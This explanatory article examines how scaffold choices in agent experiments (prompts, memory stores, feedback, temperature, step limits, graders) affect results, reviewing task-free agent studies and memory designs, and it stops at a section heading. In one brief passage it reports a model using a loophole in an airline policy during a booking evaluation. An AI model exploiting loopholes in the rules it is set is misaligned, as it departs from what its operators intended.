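# How scaffolding choices affect the results of autonomous agent experiments

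## What is an agent scaffold, and what does it mean to repeat an agent experiment?

An autonomous agent is a large language model running inside a program that lets it act. Researchers call this program the scaffold, or the harness. On its own, the model only takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a file, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next. The scaffold builds the model's input, carries out the commands the model returns, stores what may be useful later and eventually ends the run. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) write an agent as a pair, A = ⟨M, H⟩, where M is the model and H is the harness. One model together with one scaffold makes a system, and a run is one complete execution of that system.

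Researchers run agent experiments to learn how many software bugs an agent fixes, whether it breaks a rule it ought to keep, or what it does when nobody gives it a task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines evaluating "an agent" as evaluating the model and its harness (another name for the scaffold) working together. It is hard to work out how much of a finding comes from each, and the first step is to know what the scaffold does.

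### Two cycles of a small task

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, works internally. A smaller task goes through much the same stages. Suppose a user gives an agent access to a software project and asks which licence the project uses. The agent has one tool, a command line it can use to read files.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt. In Codex, the prompt contains the standing instructions, the tool definitions, a note on what the sandbox (the restricted area where commands run) permits, the current folder and, last, the user's request. The scaffold's author does not control the whole prompt, because OpenAI's server sets the order of the first items and supplies the system message.

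In the first cycle, the model replies with a line of reasoning and a request to run `cat LICENSE`, which prints the file named LICENSE. The scaffold has to parse the reply by finding the command and checking its form. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that even this step varies. SWE-agent comes with ten different parsers. AutoCodeRover makes a second model call to turn the first reply into a structured request, with up to five tries. When a reply contains no valid command, mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold, raises an internal FormatError signal and can add a message about it to the history so that the model tries again. Here the command is well formed, so the scaffold runs it, and the operating system returns an error because no such file exists. The scaffold could end the run, but this one copies the error text into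 the prompt, below the request that caused it, and calls the model again.

In the second cycle, the input is the old prompt plus the failed request and the error. The model now requests `cat README.md`, and the file is very long. Every model has a context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time, so the scaffold has to shorten something. Once the whole conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a smaller list of items. The scaffold in this example cuts the middle out of any long file, so the licence, in the last line, is kept. A scaffold that kept only the beginning would have removed the answer before the model saw it. The example scaffold also writes a note to its memory store ("licence: end of README.md"), which it can put into a later prompt, and returns the shortened file to the model as feedback.

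On the third call, the model replies with a sentence that names the licence and contains no command. Codex ends the loop when a message contains no tool request. Mini-swe-agent uses one signal for a submitted answer and another, LimitsExceeded, for a run that has reached its limit.

The feedback a scaffold gives the model may be false. One code path in Agentless, another of the scaffolds that Rombaut read, answers every edit request with the same success message. The scaffold collects the proposed edits and applies them afterwards, and the model never receives the real state of the file.

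### The ReAct loop

The cycle above, in which the model reasons, acts and receives an observation, has the name ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting". Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced it as a way of prompting. Their starting point is an agent that at step t has a context

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t),

the sequence of all observations o and actions a so far, and picks its next action on the basis of that context. ReAct enlarges the set of possible actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L is a thought. It leaves the environment alone and brings back no observation, but it becomes part of the context for the next step. In the licence example, "there is no LICENSE file, so the README may name it" is a thought and `cat README.md` is an ordinary action. The thought changes what happens next only because the scaffold keeps it in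 the prompt.

For their question-answering tests, Yao and colleagues gave a frozen model, PaLM-540B, a few hand-written examples and three actions: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string in it, and finish with an answer. They capped runs at seven steps on one set of questions and five on the other because they had found that more steps did not help. Their scaffold, ReAct, had the model write thoughts as well as actions, and it did better than a version without the thoughts. In one failure specific to ReAct, the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions without leaving the loop.

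The reason for ReAct's gains is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes them to the similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task, and finds that changes as small as swapping synonyms into the examples could disrupt performance. This criticism applies to the prompts and the explanation for their success, and largely doesn't affect the case for the loop as a piece of engineering. Seven of the 13 scaffolds in Rombaut's sample use a plain sequential ReAct loop as their main control structure.

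### What a study can vary

Every stage of the licence example involved a setting that somebody chose. Sampling temperature needs some explanation first, because it works inside the call to the model. A language model gives each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word) a score z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T is the temperature. Suppose that in the first cycle only two continuations matter, LICENSE with a score of 2 and README with a score of 1. At T = 1, the model chooses LICENSE in 73% of runs and README in 27%. At T = 0.5, the split is 88% to 12%. As T approaches zero, the share of runs choosing LICENSE approaches 100%. The runs that start with README never produce the error message, so their history differs from that of the LICENSE runs from the second call onwards.

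Published set-ups use different temperatures. The research organisation Epoch AI compared libraries for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions, and found default temperatures of 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on one model, average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread no wider than it saw when repeating a single implementation. Temperature may therefore matter little for one-shot questions, but this is only weak evidence that the same is true for agents, because an agent's early choices affect its later input.

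| Part | What it settles | Examples of the range |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions ahead of the task | None, one line, or a long text, depending on library and model (Epoch AI) |
| Tools | Which actions the model can request | From 0 in Aider to 37 action classes in Moatless Tools (Rombaut) |
| Memory | What the scaffold keeps and can put back | Nothing after the session, or files of project conventions |
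| Feedback | What comes back after an action | Real output, error text, or Agentless's fixed success line |
| Context handling | How the history shrinks | Truncation, summaries, dropping old tool results; seven strategies in 13 agents (Rombaut) |
| Sampling temperature | How random each reply is | 0.0 to 1.0 by default (Epoch AI) |
| Step limit | When the run ends regardless | 5 or 7 steps (Yao and colleagues); 150 in one part of the Prometheus agent (Rombaut) |
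| Grader | What counts as success | Automated tests, a second model, a human reader (Anthropic) |

Sources define the scaffold differently. Epoch AI includes sampling parameters, while Guo and colleagues divide the scaffold into six components (observation, context, control loop, action, stored state and verification) and do not list sampling parameters separately. The grader is normally part of the software that runs the experiment rather than the scaffold, but it also affects the result. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the simulated customer a better solution than the test's designers had foreseen, but the grader recorded a failure.

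### Repeating a result

People use "reproducible" to mean several different things. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from ACM, the main professional body for computing, defines three related terms. Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result when it runs the same set-up again. Reproducibility means that another team gets the same result using the original materials. Replicability means that an independent team gets the same result after building all the materials itself. Older papers may use the last two terms the other way round, because ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* swapped "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020. Sensitivity is a separate concept that describes how much a result changes when one stated part of the set-up changes.

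Suppose the licence agent runs at a temperature of 1 with a limit of two model calls. Only the runs that start with README finish in time, so the true success rate is 27%. The transcripts will differ from run to run, but the team can hope to repeat the rate. With 100 runs per batch, most batches will have between 18 and 36 successes. With ten runs per batch, one success in the first batch and five in the second could easily be due to chance. The result also depends on which summary the team reports. Anthropic distinguishes pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k tries, from pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. For this agent and three tries, pass@k is 61% and pass^k is 2%.

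To reproduce an agent experiment, a second team downloads the scaffold and runs it with the same model. The team needs the exact version of the code. Rombaut tied each analysis to a specific commit (a saved state of the code) because several of the agents were changing during the study. The team also needs to access the model in the same way. Epoch AI cites a report from the developer MiniMax that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 points between MiniMax's own programming interface and the standard one. A team could therefore use the right model and tasks and still get a result far from the published one.

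The licence agent's success rate is sensitive to its settings. Raising the limit from two calls to three increases the rate from 27% to 100%, assuming nothing else goes wrong. Keeping the limit at two but lowering the temperature to zero reduces the rate to 0%.

Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward, had a similar problem in the 2010s. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with one algorithm, TRPO, and identical settings. They changed only the random seed, the number that starts the program's random-number generator. When they split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group, the two learning curves differed enough to look like the results of two different algorithms (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016). *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that every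 deep reinforcement learning paper in their review, their own included, used five seeds or fewer. Results also depended on the code. Three existing implementations of TRPO, with the same network size and settings and on the same robot, ended with average scores of about 1,939, 834 and 205. Henderson and colleagues asked researchers to run many seeds, test for significance and publish every setting and implementation detail. More recently, in *GzDRL* (2026), a framework for training simulated robots, five runs with one seed produced coinciding curves, while the curves from five runs with different seeds spread widely. Agent researchers often can't control the seed because, as Epoch AI notes, not every company that serves a model lets the user set one.

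### From the system to the model

At temperature zero with a limit of two calls, the licence agent fails every time. Its makers can repeat that result, and another laboratory can reproduce it. It is correct to report that this system does not find the licence, but false to report that the model cannot, because the model would find it if allowed one more call.

People read an agent's score as a property of the model, as a sign of progress on the benchmark, or as a property of the agent. In the position paper *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that only the last reading is well defined as it stands. This seems right, since it follows from how the loop works, however large or small the scaffold's effect turns out to be. Let s_t be everything the system holds at step t, including any memory store. The scaffold applies a function c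 to s_t, and the model draws its next action from π(a | c(s_t)). The model therefore has access only to the part of s_t that the scaffold gives it.

Sources disagree about the size of that effect. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, among frontier models of comparable strength, the scaffold often matters more than the model. Rombaut declines to compare published scores across agents, partly because the agents used different models, and considers model capability the larger confounder. The two claims conflict less than they appear to, since the first excludes cases where one model is far stronger than the others.

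Attributing a system's result to its model requires further evidence, such as showing that the result survives a change of scaffold or comparing several models inside one scaffold, though such a comparison only supports conclusions about that scaffold. Much published work does neither. Rombaut cites a study that compared runs of the OpenHands agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet with runs of the Prometheus agent using DeepSeek-V3. Both the model and the scaffold differ, so the comparison can't show which one caused a difference in behaviour. The division of work between model and scaffold also changes over time. Guo and colleagues describe training models to plan, use tools and recover from errors, which scaffolds used to handle. One system might reread a file before editing it because of an instruction, and another because of training, but the list of commands would look the same in both.

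## What do agents do when they are given no task?

In a task-free experiment, researchers run an agent without giving it a goal and record what it does. This has some practical interest because agents in ordinary use also have idle periods and vague instructions. Behaviour that nobody asked for does not necessarily come from the model. The scaffold could matter more here than in an ordinary test, because it still builds the model's input, and without a task that input is nearly all the model has to go on.

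Two experiments that gave agents no task had very different results. In the first, every agent found a project or a subject to think about. In the second, more than four in five runs ended without the agent writing any files.

### Eighteen runs in one scaffold

*What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2026) presents an experiment that Szeider first published in September 2025. He ran six models three times each: GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Opus and Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini from Google, and Grok from xAI. The system prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted. The software is a ReAct loop without a termination condition, so each run lasted the full ten cycles. *ContReAct* (Szeider, 2026), a later workshop paper on the software, calls it a feedback-based architecture.

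The agent had no internet access and could not run code. It could save notes under labels in a key-value memory and read them back in a later cycle. It could also message the operator, the person running the experiment, who replied only when the agent had written first. A template had the agent reflect on what it had done and plan what to do next, and the scaffold fed this text back into later cycles. The scaffold added a warning when the agent's new text was too similar to its earlier text, with thresholds at 70% and 80% similarity.

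Szeider identified and named three patterns in the 18 runs. In seven runs, the agent set itself a project and built things like spreadsheet templates and daily routines (Systematic Production). In four, it experimented on itself, for example by testing whether it could predict its own next action (Methodological Self-Inquiry). In the other seven, it went straight to philosophical questions about its own nature (Recursive Conceptualization).

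| Model | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Production | Production | Production |
| o3 | Production | Production | Production |
| Opus | Conceptualization | Conceptualization | Conceptualization |
| Gemini | Conceptualization | Self-inquiry | Conceptualization |
| Sonnet | Conceptualization | Self-inquiry | Self-inquiry |
| Grok | Conceptualization | Self-inquiry | Production |

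Szeider concludes from this, in a March 2026 lecture, that autonomous behaviour is "stable and model-specific". Later he goes further and says that, with no task, goal or audience, "whatever emerges comes from the model". His evidence is still the 18 runs in the table. These conclusions combine three claims that need separate evidence: that a model behaves the same way from run to run, that models differ from each other, and that the scaffold isn't responsible.

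### What three identical runs can show

Three of the six models followed one pattern in all three of their runs. To see how much this says about stability, let p be the chance that a run of Opus turns out philosophical. If the runs are independent, the chance of getting three philosophical runs out of three is p³. A two-sided 95% confidence interval excludes values of p that are so low that the observed result, or a more extreme one, would have a probability below 2.5%. The lower limit therefore solves

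p³ = 0.025, which gives p = 0.025^(1/3) ≈ 0.29.

So this result is compatible with Opus doing something other than philosophy in up to 71% of its runs. If Opus were philosophical in 60% of runs, an experiment with three runs would still find it philosophical every time with probability 0.6³, or 22%. Three runs are therefore too few to call a model deterministic. Ten philosophical runs out of ten would raise the lower limit to 69%, and 36 out of 36 would raise it above 90%.

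Taken together, the 18 runs are reasonable evidence that something about the models mattered, even though they don't give a precise rate for any single model. If the model made no difference, the 18 labels (seven, four and seven) would be distributed at random among the six models, and three or more models would have the same label on all their runs in only about 1.2% of possible arrangements.

This calculation has some problems. Szeider derived the three categories from the same runs he then sorted into them, and categories chosen this way tend to fit their data well. GPT-5 and o3 come from the same company, so their matching results may not be fully independent. The sampling temperature and the limit on output length also differed by model, so a difference between two rows of the table could be partly due to these settings.

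He also had six models sort the finished transcripts into the three patterns. They matched his label in 97.6% of cases for Systematic Production and 85.7% for Recursive Conceptualization, but only 45.8% for Methodological Self-Inquiry, which they often confused with Recursive Conceptualization. Overall agreement was 0.65 by Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The distinction between building things and thinking about oneself seems solid, but the one between the two self-reflective patterns seems much weaker. Gemini, Sonnet and Grok all have runs in both of those self-reflective patterns.

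### What the scaffold may have added

All six models ran in the same scaffold, so its code can't by itself explain why GPT-5 behaved differently from Opus, but it can explain why these three patterns appeared and not others. For instance, all the agents settled into a routine of reflecting and planning, but the template called for both, so this regularity is poor evidence of what models do spontaneously. The similarity warnings also made it less likely that an agent would repeat itself until the run ended. Szeider did not remove the memory store or the self-feedback in any run, so nobody knows what the same models would have done without them.

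The agents also had very different amounts of their own writing fed back to them. An agent's reflections over a run totaled between 500 and 35,800 characters, a roughly seventyfold difference. Production runs averaged about 10,200 characters, compared with 21,000 for conceptualization and 23,700 for self-inquiry. The cause is hard to determine. A model inclined to introspection may write more, but a model that writes long reflections for any reason then has more text about itself in its next prompt, which could make it more introspective. The different output limits also complicate the comparison.

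The operator also influenced the agents. In one run, an agent connected Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which concern the limits of formal proof, to its own nature. The operator questioned the connection, and the agent turned from philosophical analogies to scientific theories. Later the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent built its final thoughts about meaning around that remark. The self-inquiry runs averaged 6.8 messages to the operator, compared with 1.3 for the production runs.

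Szeider tested this part of the scaffold by running the same models another 18 times with messaging switched off. Four of the original 18 runs had shown Methodological Self-Inquiry. None of the new runs did, and the four showed one of the other two patterns when repeated. This is the only ablation in the experiment, and it suggests that Methodological Self-Inquiry depended on having somebody to talk to. The numbers are small, though. If messaging had no effect, a gap this large would still come up about one time in ten, assuming the runs are independent. The model raters could also hardly recognise this pattern.

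What some models reported about themselves also depended partly on the history supplied by the scaffold. After the tenth cycle, Szeider asked the agents to rate their own experience on a scale from 1 (no experience) to 10 (full sapience). He put this question to each of the six models with each of the 18 histories, so a model could receive another model's history as its own past. The ratings depended a lot on which model was answering, and the correlation between raters was only 0.23. But Grok's average rating was 1.0 with its own histories and 9.3 with Sonnet's. The corresponding averages were 1.0 and 5.3 for o3, and 1.0 and 3.7 for GPT-5.

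*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026), a later experiment, supports the same caution. It built on the same architecture but gave the agent an impossible task, which was to submit data to a checker that rejected every submission for a new reason. The agent also had to rate its own strain from 1 to 7 with each tool call. One tool was described as clearing accumulated state and returning the agent to a neutral baseline, but it only returned a short message saying it had done so.

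Szeider tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 at temperature zero. After an agent used a tool with a soothing description, its reported strain fell by 1.17 points on average, and the drop was significant for all four models. A status-check tool with a neutral description changed the ratings by 0.00 for Opus and −0.08 for GPT-5.1. When Szeider kept the soothing description but gave the tool a plainer reply, the drop was 1.29 points, about the same as before. So a few sentences in a tool's definition were enough to change how four models described their own condition. The tool format required these ratings, and it is unclear whether remarks that agents volunteer would shift in the same way. Still, it would be unwise to treat an agent's account of itself in a task-free run as a fixed trait of the model.

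### Agents with a folder of records

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) ran a much larger experiment in which the agents had something to work on. They built four folders of files, each modelled on a routine job in public services: allocating a participatory budget, planning hospital wards, compiling a course catalogue and monitoring waterways. Each folder contained unfinished business, such as reviews awaiting a decision or gaps in the records, with a correct resolution that could be checked against the files. Nothing in the folder changed unless the agent changed it, so an agent that wrote a report partway through a run was not responding to a new event, such as an incoming email.

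The agent could list, read, write and extend files, create folders, run restricted Python code, or call an action named finish. Each action came with a free-text thought. Three of the four system prompts were open-ended: "Do what you want.", "Explore the environment and decide what to do." and "You have no assigned task." The fourth, a baseline, asked for a short summary of the files. Ten models, four prompts, four folders and 15 random seeds gave 2,400 runs, 1,800 of them with an open-ended prompt. Each run lasted up to 50 turns and used a temperature of 0.7.

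Agents given no task mostly explored. In the open-ended runs, 96.9% read the domain records, but only 18.7% produced an artifact, such as a file, or set themselves a task. When agents were explicitly asked for a summary, 86.0% produced something, but only half read the records they were supposed to summarise. Across all 93,594 turns, 84.1% were exploration, and about a third of that exploration was rereading files.

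Of the open-ended runs, 80.3% were classed as "idle", meaning that the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the turn or time limit. An agent that spent 50 turns comparing budget figures, or wondering what it was, would count as idle if it saved nothing. In a further 2.7% of runs, the agent read at least five records and then stopped on its own. In 6.3%, it wrote only boilerplate, such as a file saying "hello world". In 9.3%, it wrote something that agreed with the records, and in 1.4% it wrote something that contradicted them.

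Some of the idle agents may have been waiting for input from a person. In 32.4% of the open-ended runs, the agent stated in its thoughts that it needed an instruction or a clarification, but none of its available actions let it ask for one. Kozachek and Srivastava list this among their limitations, because an agent that would have asked a question is recorded as inactive. In Szeider's scaffold, the same agent could have messaged the operator and acted on the reply.

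They compared these results with 1,000 runs of the same ten models in a nearly empty sandbox, 750 of them under the open-ended prompts. Those runs had a limit of 100 turns, so they cut both sets off at 50 turns and classified them with the same code. Overall, agents produced something in 18.7% of runs with the records and 16.0% without them, a small difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.11 before any correction for multiple tests).

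Individual models showed large changes in both directions, which partly cancel out in this average. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 10.7% in the sandbox to 32.2% with the records (21.6 points before rounding), and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.0% to 18.3%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 49.3% to 33.9%, and Apertus-8B from 98.7% to 90.0%. The average change, ignoring direction, was 7.5 points. Randomly shuffling the "sandbox" and "records" labels within each model produced an average above 3.6 points in only 5% of shuffles, so chance is a poor explanation. The overall rate also depended on which models were in the sample. Without Apertus and Gemma-3-12B, it was 12.1% with the records and 7.7% in the sandbox (p = 0.003, again uncorrected).

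The models ranked fairly similarly by production in the two settings, with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would mean the same order). Apertus, Llama and Claude ranked highest in both. But six of the ten models tied at 0.0% in the sandbox, so the correlation mostly reflects the gap between a few productive models and the rest, rather than the order among the rest. For the share of runs that read the records, the correlation was only 0.19. The sandbox was probably a poor place to measure reading, because it had only two files beyond the introductory ones, compared with nine to eleven in the scenarios.

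Gemma produced nothing in either setting, but the two zeros may not mean the same thing. In the sandbox, the scaffold could not parse 54.7% of Gemma's turns, so the zero may only show that the model and scaffold failed to communicate. With the records, Gemma made only 0.02 invalid actions per run, so it had no trouble with the format, and the zero describes its behaviour. It is unclear why the format caused trouble in only one setting. Kozachek and Srivastava report their comparisons with and without Gemma, and leaving out Gemma alone changes none of the main effects.

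### Rewording the prompt and running it again

Kozachek and Srivastava also tested how much their results depended on the exact wording of the prompts. They wrote two paraphrases each of "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." They then ran ten seeds for every combination of model (Llama or Qwen), wording and folder, 320 runs in all.

The kind of output stayed the same across wordings. Llama always wrote boilerplate and never contradicted the records. Qwen never wrote boilerplate, and the few files it did write agreed with the records. But the rates varied a lot. Across the four folders, Llama produced something in 17 of 40 runs with "No task has been assigned to you." and in 32 of 40 with "There is currently no task for you to complete." In the education folder, Qwen stated in 60% of runs with the original freedom prompt that it needed an instruction. It did so in none of the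 runs with one rewording and in all of them with the other.

A change that looks larger had less effect. Another 600 runs used the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing.", which points to the material but still names no task. For the nine models that could be run as before, 19% of runs produced something, compared with 17% under the open-ended prompts. So one can't predict the size of an effect from how different two prompts look to a human reader.

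They then repeated one condition, "Do what you want." in the participatory-budget folder, with the same 15 seeds for each model. The order of the models by production was again similar (0.85), and nine of ten kept their most common outcome. The exception was Llama, which changed from idle to boilerplate and went from producing in 53% of runs to 100%. Apertus went from 73% to 100%. With 15 runs in each batch, a single model would change as much as Llama did by chance less than 1% of the time, so something other than sampling may have changed between the batches. Llama's change also weakens the evidence on the effect of wording, because the two rewordings of the freedom prompt had moved it from 53% to between 80% and 100% in this folder, and repeating the original prompt moved it just as far.

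The repeat wasn't exact for every model. The provider no longer served Claude Sonnet 4, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 took its place, and the share of runs with a file contradicting the records rose from 13% to 40%. The rise could come from the newer model, from a change in how it was run, or both, because Sonnet 4.5 ran through Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line program for coding agents, which accepts no temperature or seed setting. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite also moved to a different access service.

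Kozachek and Srivastava accept that their figures for single models depend on the exact prompts and vary between repeats. They stand by the kinds of outcome and the direction of the main contrasts, which seems fair. Even 15 runs were too few to establish Llama's rate or its most common outcome, which gives some idea of what three runs per model could have missed.

### Why the two pictures differ

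The one finding common to both experiments is that models behave differently within the same scaffold. In the second experiment, production under the open-ended prompts ranged from 0.0% for Gemma to 90.0% for Apertus, a far wider range than the difference between the four folders. This result fits Szeider's claim that behaviour is model-specific, and is based on 180 runs per model instead of three.

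Szeider's memory store and self-feedback may have kept his agents busy, since the second scaffold had no comparable parts. But the two set-ups also differ in almost every other way, so something else could explain the result.

| | Szeider | Kozachek and Srivastava |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six frontier models | Ten models, from small open ones to commercial ones |
| Prompt | No external task, do what you want | Three open-ended wordings |
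| Surroundings | No work files, a human operator | Files, nobody to write to |
| Memory store | Labelled notes | No separate store, though agents could write files |
| Self-feedback | Reflect-and-plan template, similarity warnings | No such template |
| End of a run | After ten cycles | When the agent calls finish, or at the limit |
| Temperature | Differed by model | 0.7 |
| Measure | Pattern of the whole run | Fixed rules for each turn and each file |

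Any of these rows could account for part of the contrast. Larger models may be better at finding something to do. An agent that gets a reply from a person has a reason to continue, and an agent with a folder of somebody else's records may hesitate to touch them. The last row matters as much as the others because the two experiments counted different things. Most of Szeider's philosophical runs would probably count as idle under the second experiment's rules, unless the agent saved its thoughts in a file.

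In the second experiment, the sandbox runs contained less reflection than the runs with records (1.97 turns per run against 2.91). At least for those ten models in that scaffold, taking the material away did not increase reflection. An empty environment therefore looks like a weak explanation for why Szeider's agents, which had no work in front of them, reflected on themselves.

Claude Sonnet 4 is the only model that took part in both experiments, so its results give slightly stronger evidence that the set-up matters. In Szeider's scaffold, which had no way to stop early, one of its three runs was philosophical and the other two were experiments on itself. In the public-service folders, it typically read each file once, wrote a single summary and stopped, though in one example it stopped at turn 9 without having written a file. If both teams received the same version of the model, something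 in each set-up brought out these behaviours, and neither is simply what Sonnet 4 does when given no task. Finding out which part of the set-up was responsible would require running the same models in both scaffolds and changing one component at a time.

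## How does the design of memory change what an agent does?

A note saved in step 3 of a run can affect step 30 only if the scaffold puts it back into the prompt. Szeider's task-free agents saved labelled notes and reread them in later cycles, but there are many other ways to build a memory store. A survey by Du (2026), *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, describes them all with two equations. At step t, the agent takes the action

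a_t = π(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t),

where x_t is the new input, M_t is everything in the store, g_t is the current set of goals and R is the rule for reading from the store. The scaffold then updates the store:

M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t).

Here o_t is the feedback from the environment and r_t is a reward, if there is one. The rule U can add, merge, rewrite or delete records. Each action affects what goes into the store, and the store affects the next action, so a change to either rule can alter the rest of the run.

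### What each design puts into the prompt

Suppose an agent is on step 41 of tidying a spreadsheet and plans to convert the dates in column F. In step 2, the user wrote "never change column F", and in step 17, a tool returned "converter crashed on empty cells". Both messages matter now, and the memory design determines whether the model receives them.

| Design | What the prompt for step 41 contains | Rule about column F | Crash |
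|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | All 40 steps, word for word | Present | Present |
| Truncated history | Steps 35 to 40 | Missing | Missing |
| Running summary | A paragraph, rewritten every few steps | Present if every rewrite kept it | Present if every rewrite kept it |
| Key-value notes | Labelled entries that the agent chose to save | Present if the agent saved it | Present if the agent saved it |
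| Retrieval by similarity | The old steps most like the current one | Probably present | Probably missing |
| Stored lessons or skills | General advice or code from earlier runs | Missing | Present only if an earlier run led to advice about it |

A simple retrieval method turns each text into a list of word counts and measures the similarity of two texts as the cosine of the angle between their lists. "Convert column F dates" and "never change column F" have four words each and share two, so their similarity is 2/(√4 × √4) = 0.5. The crash message shares no words with the plan, since "convert" and "converter" count as different words, so its similarity is 0. Better measures would probably connect the message to the plan, but Du points out that the most similar record isn't always the most useful.

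Running summaries can lose rare details with each rewrite, a weakness Du calls summarization drift. If each rewrite had an 80% chance of keeping the rule about column F, the rule would survive three rewrites only 51% of the time.

Two systems from 2023 made the last two designs well known. Generative Agents, a simulated town with 25 characters, stored each observation with a timestamp and an importance score and retrieved observations later. Voyager, which played Minecraft, saved working routines as programs it could run again. Many current agents combine several designs.

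### Writing, selecting and timing

Even with one kind of memory store, a scaffold's author has to decide what to write, which entries to show and when. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, tried to separate these decisions. They added a second model, the memory agent, which runs alongside the main model doing the task. At every step, the memory agent reads the last eight messages and edits a bank of facts and past attempts. It then adds either a short reminder or nothing to the main model's next prompt.

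The main model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the memory agent was Claude Opus 4.6. The variants were tested on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-Bench, with one conversation per task. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| What the main model receives | Successes out of 278 |
|---|---|
| No memory agent | 153 (55.0%) |
| The whole bank, at every step | 163 (58.6%) |
| A reminder drawn from the bank, at every step | 171 (61.5%) |
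| A reminder drawn from the bank, only when it seems useful | 170 (61.2%) |
| Reminders from a memory agent that has no bank | 169 (60.8%) |
| Up to ten records found by Mem0, a general retrieval system | 169 (60.8%) |

Showing the whole memory bank worked better than having no memory agent, but worse than selecting from the bank. Selecting beat showing everything by only seven conversations. If the two sets of conversations were independent, a gap at least this large would occur by chance more than half the time. Both variants had the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. The paper's main results give 61.8% for the selective system, which differs by two conversations from the figure for the same configuration in this comparison.

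The results give little evidence about when to send reminders. Sending one at every step did as well as sending one only when it seemed useful. Wu and colleagues prefer an average that gives the airline, retail and telecom tasks equal weight. On that average, the selective system leads by 64.3% to 63.5%, but the lead comes from three airline conversations.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from memory. Removing the bank reduced the number of successful conversations by only one overall. Compared with using no memory agent, this variant did worse on the airline tasks (31 successes against 34) and much better on the telecom tasks (76 against 63). Part of the improvement may come from having Opus 4.6, a stronger model that solved 66.2% of the tasks on its own, comment on Sonnet's work. When Opus also did the tasks, adding the memory agent raised its score by 2.5 points, compared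 with 6.8 for Sonnet in the main results.

Individual conversations do show how a reminder can help. In one airline case, a customer claimed to have Gold status, but the record a tool had returned showed an ordinary membership. Without the memory agent, Sonnet paid compensation based on the customer's claim. When the memory agent was present, it reminded Sonnet to rely on the verified record. Sonnet had retrieved the true status in both runs, so the error came from not using the record rather than from not having it stored.

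### Forgetting and crowding out

An agent can repeat a finished task because there is no record that it was finished. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, October 2025) described an agent that proposes its own tasks. The agent used the small model Qwen3-4B and had two kinds of memory. A buffer held every message in the current run and was cleared before the next. A file lasted across runs but contained only what the agent decided to write there.

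Nachkov and colleagues found that an agent sometimes proposed a task it had solved in the previous run, because it had not recorded solving it or had saved the result without the task. The tasks were most varied when they encouraged the agent to save the task, the action and the outcome together. A user's request for more novel tasks affected only the next run, because the agent had not saved the request.

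These observations are qualitative, without counts, and come from one small model, but they still matter for interpreting task-free experiments. An agent that writes a third program for checking square numbers may only lack a record of the first two, rather than have a fixed interest in square numbers. The prompt and the training data could also explain the repetition, since Nachkov and colleagues found that the choice of tasks was very sensitive to the prompt, and most of the tasks were common programming exercises.

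Keeping everything in memory causes different problems. Goel and Zhu (2025), in *LIFELONG-SOTOPIA*, put pairs of characters through a chain of 40 social situations. In each one, a character had a private goal, such as persuading the other to donate to a charity. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1, all now old. The prompt contained either every earlier conversation in full or a 200- to 300-word summary of each, covering what happened, which negotiation techniques worked and what the character had learned about the other person.

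With the full history, all three models became less believable and less successful over the chain. They sometimes opened a conversation by talking about an earlier situation, or confused their current goal with an old one. With summaries, GPT-4o and Gemini kept near-perfect scores, and Llama declined less than it did with the full history. The scoring somewhat exaggerates the drop in believability. GPT-4 graded each conversation from 0 to 10 and took off 5 points for each fault it found from a list of eight, so two faults were enough for a zero.

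The summaries did not necessarily help the models use their past. Most of the situations were independent of each other, and Goel and Zhu acknowledge that an agent could do almost perfectly by treating each as new. Neither condition had an empty memory, so the summaries may have helped only by removing distracting text. When Goel and Zhu added five situations that did require knowledge from earlier conversations, the models' goal scores fell sharply, even with the summaries, while human participants did as well as before. The summaries may have lost the details that mattered, or the models may have failed to use them. Running the same five situations with the full history would help to distinguish these explanations.

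### Removing one part at a time

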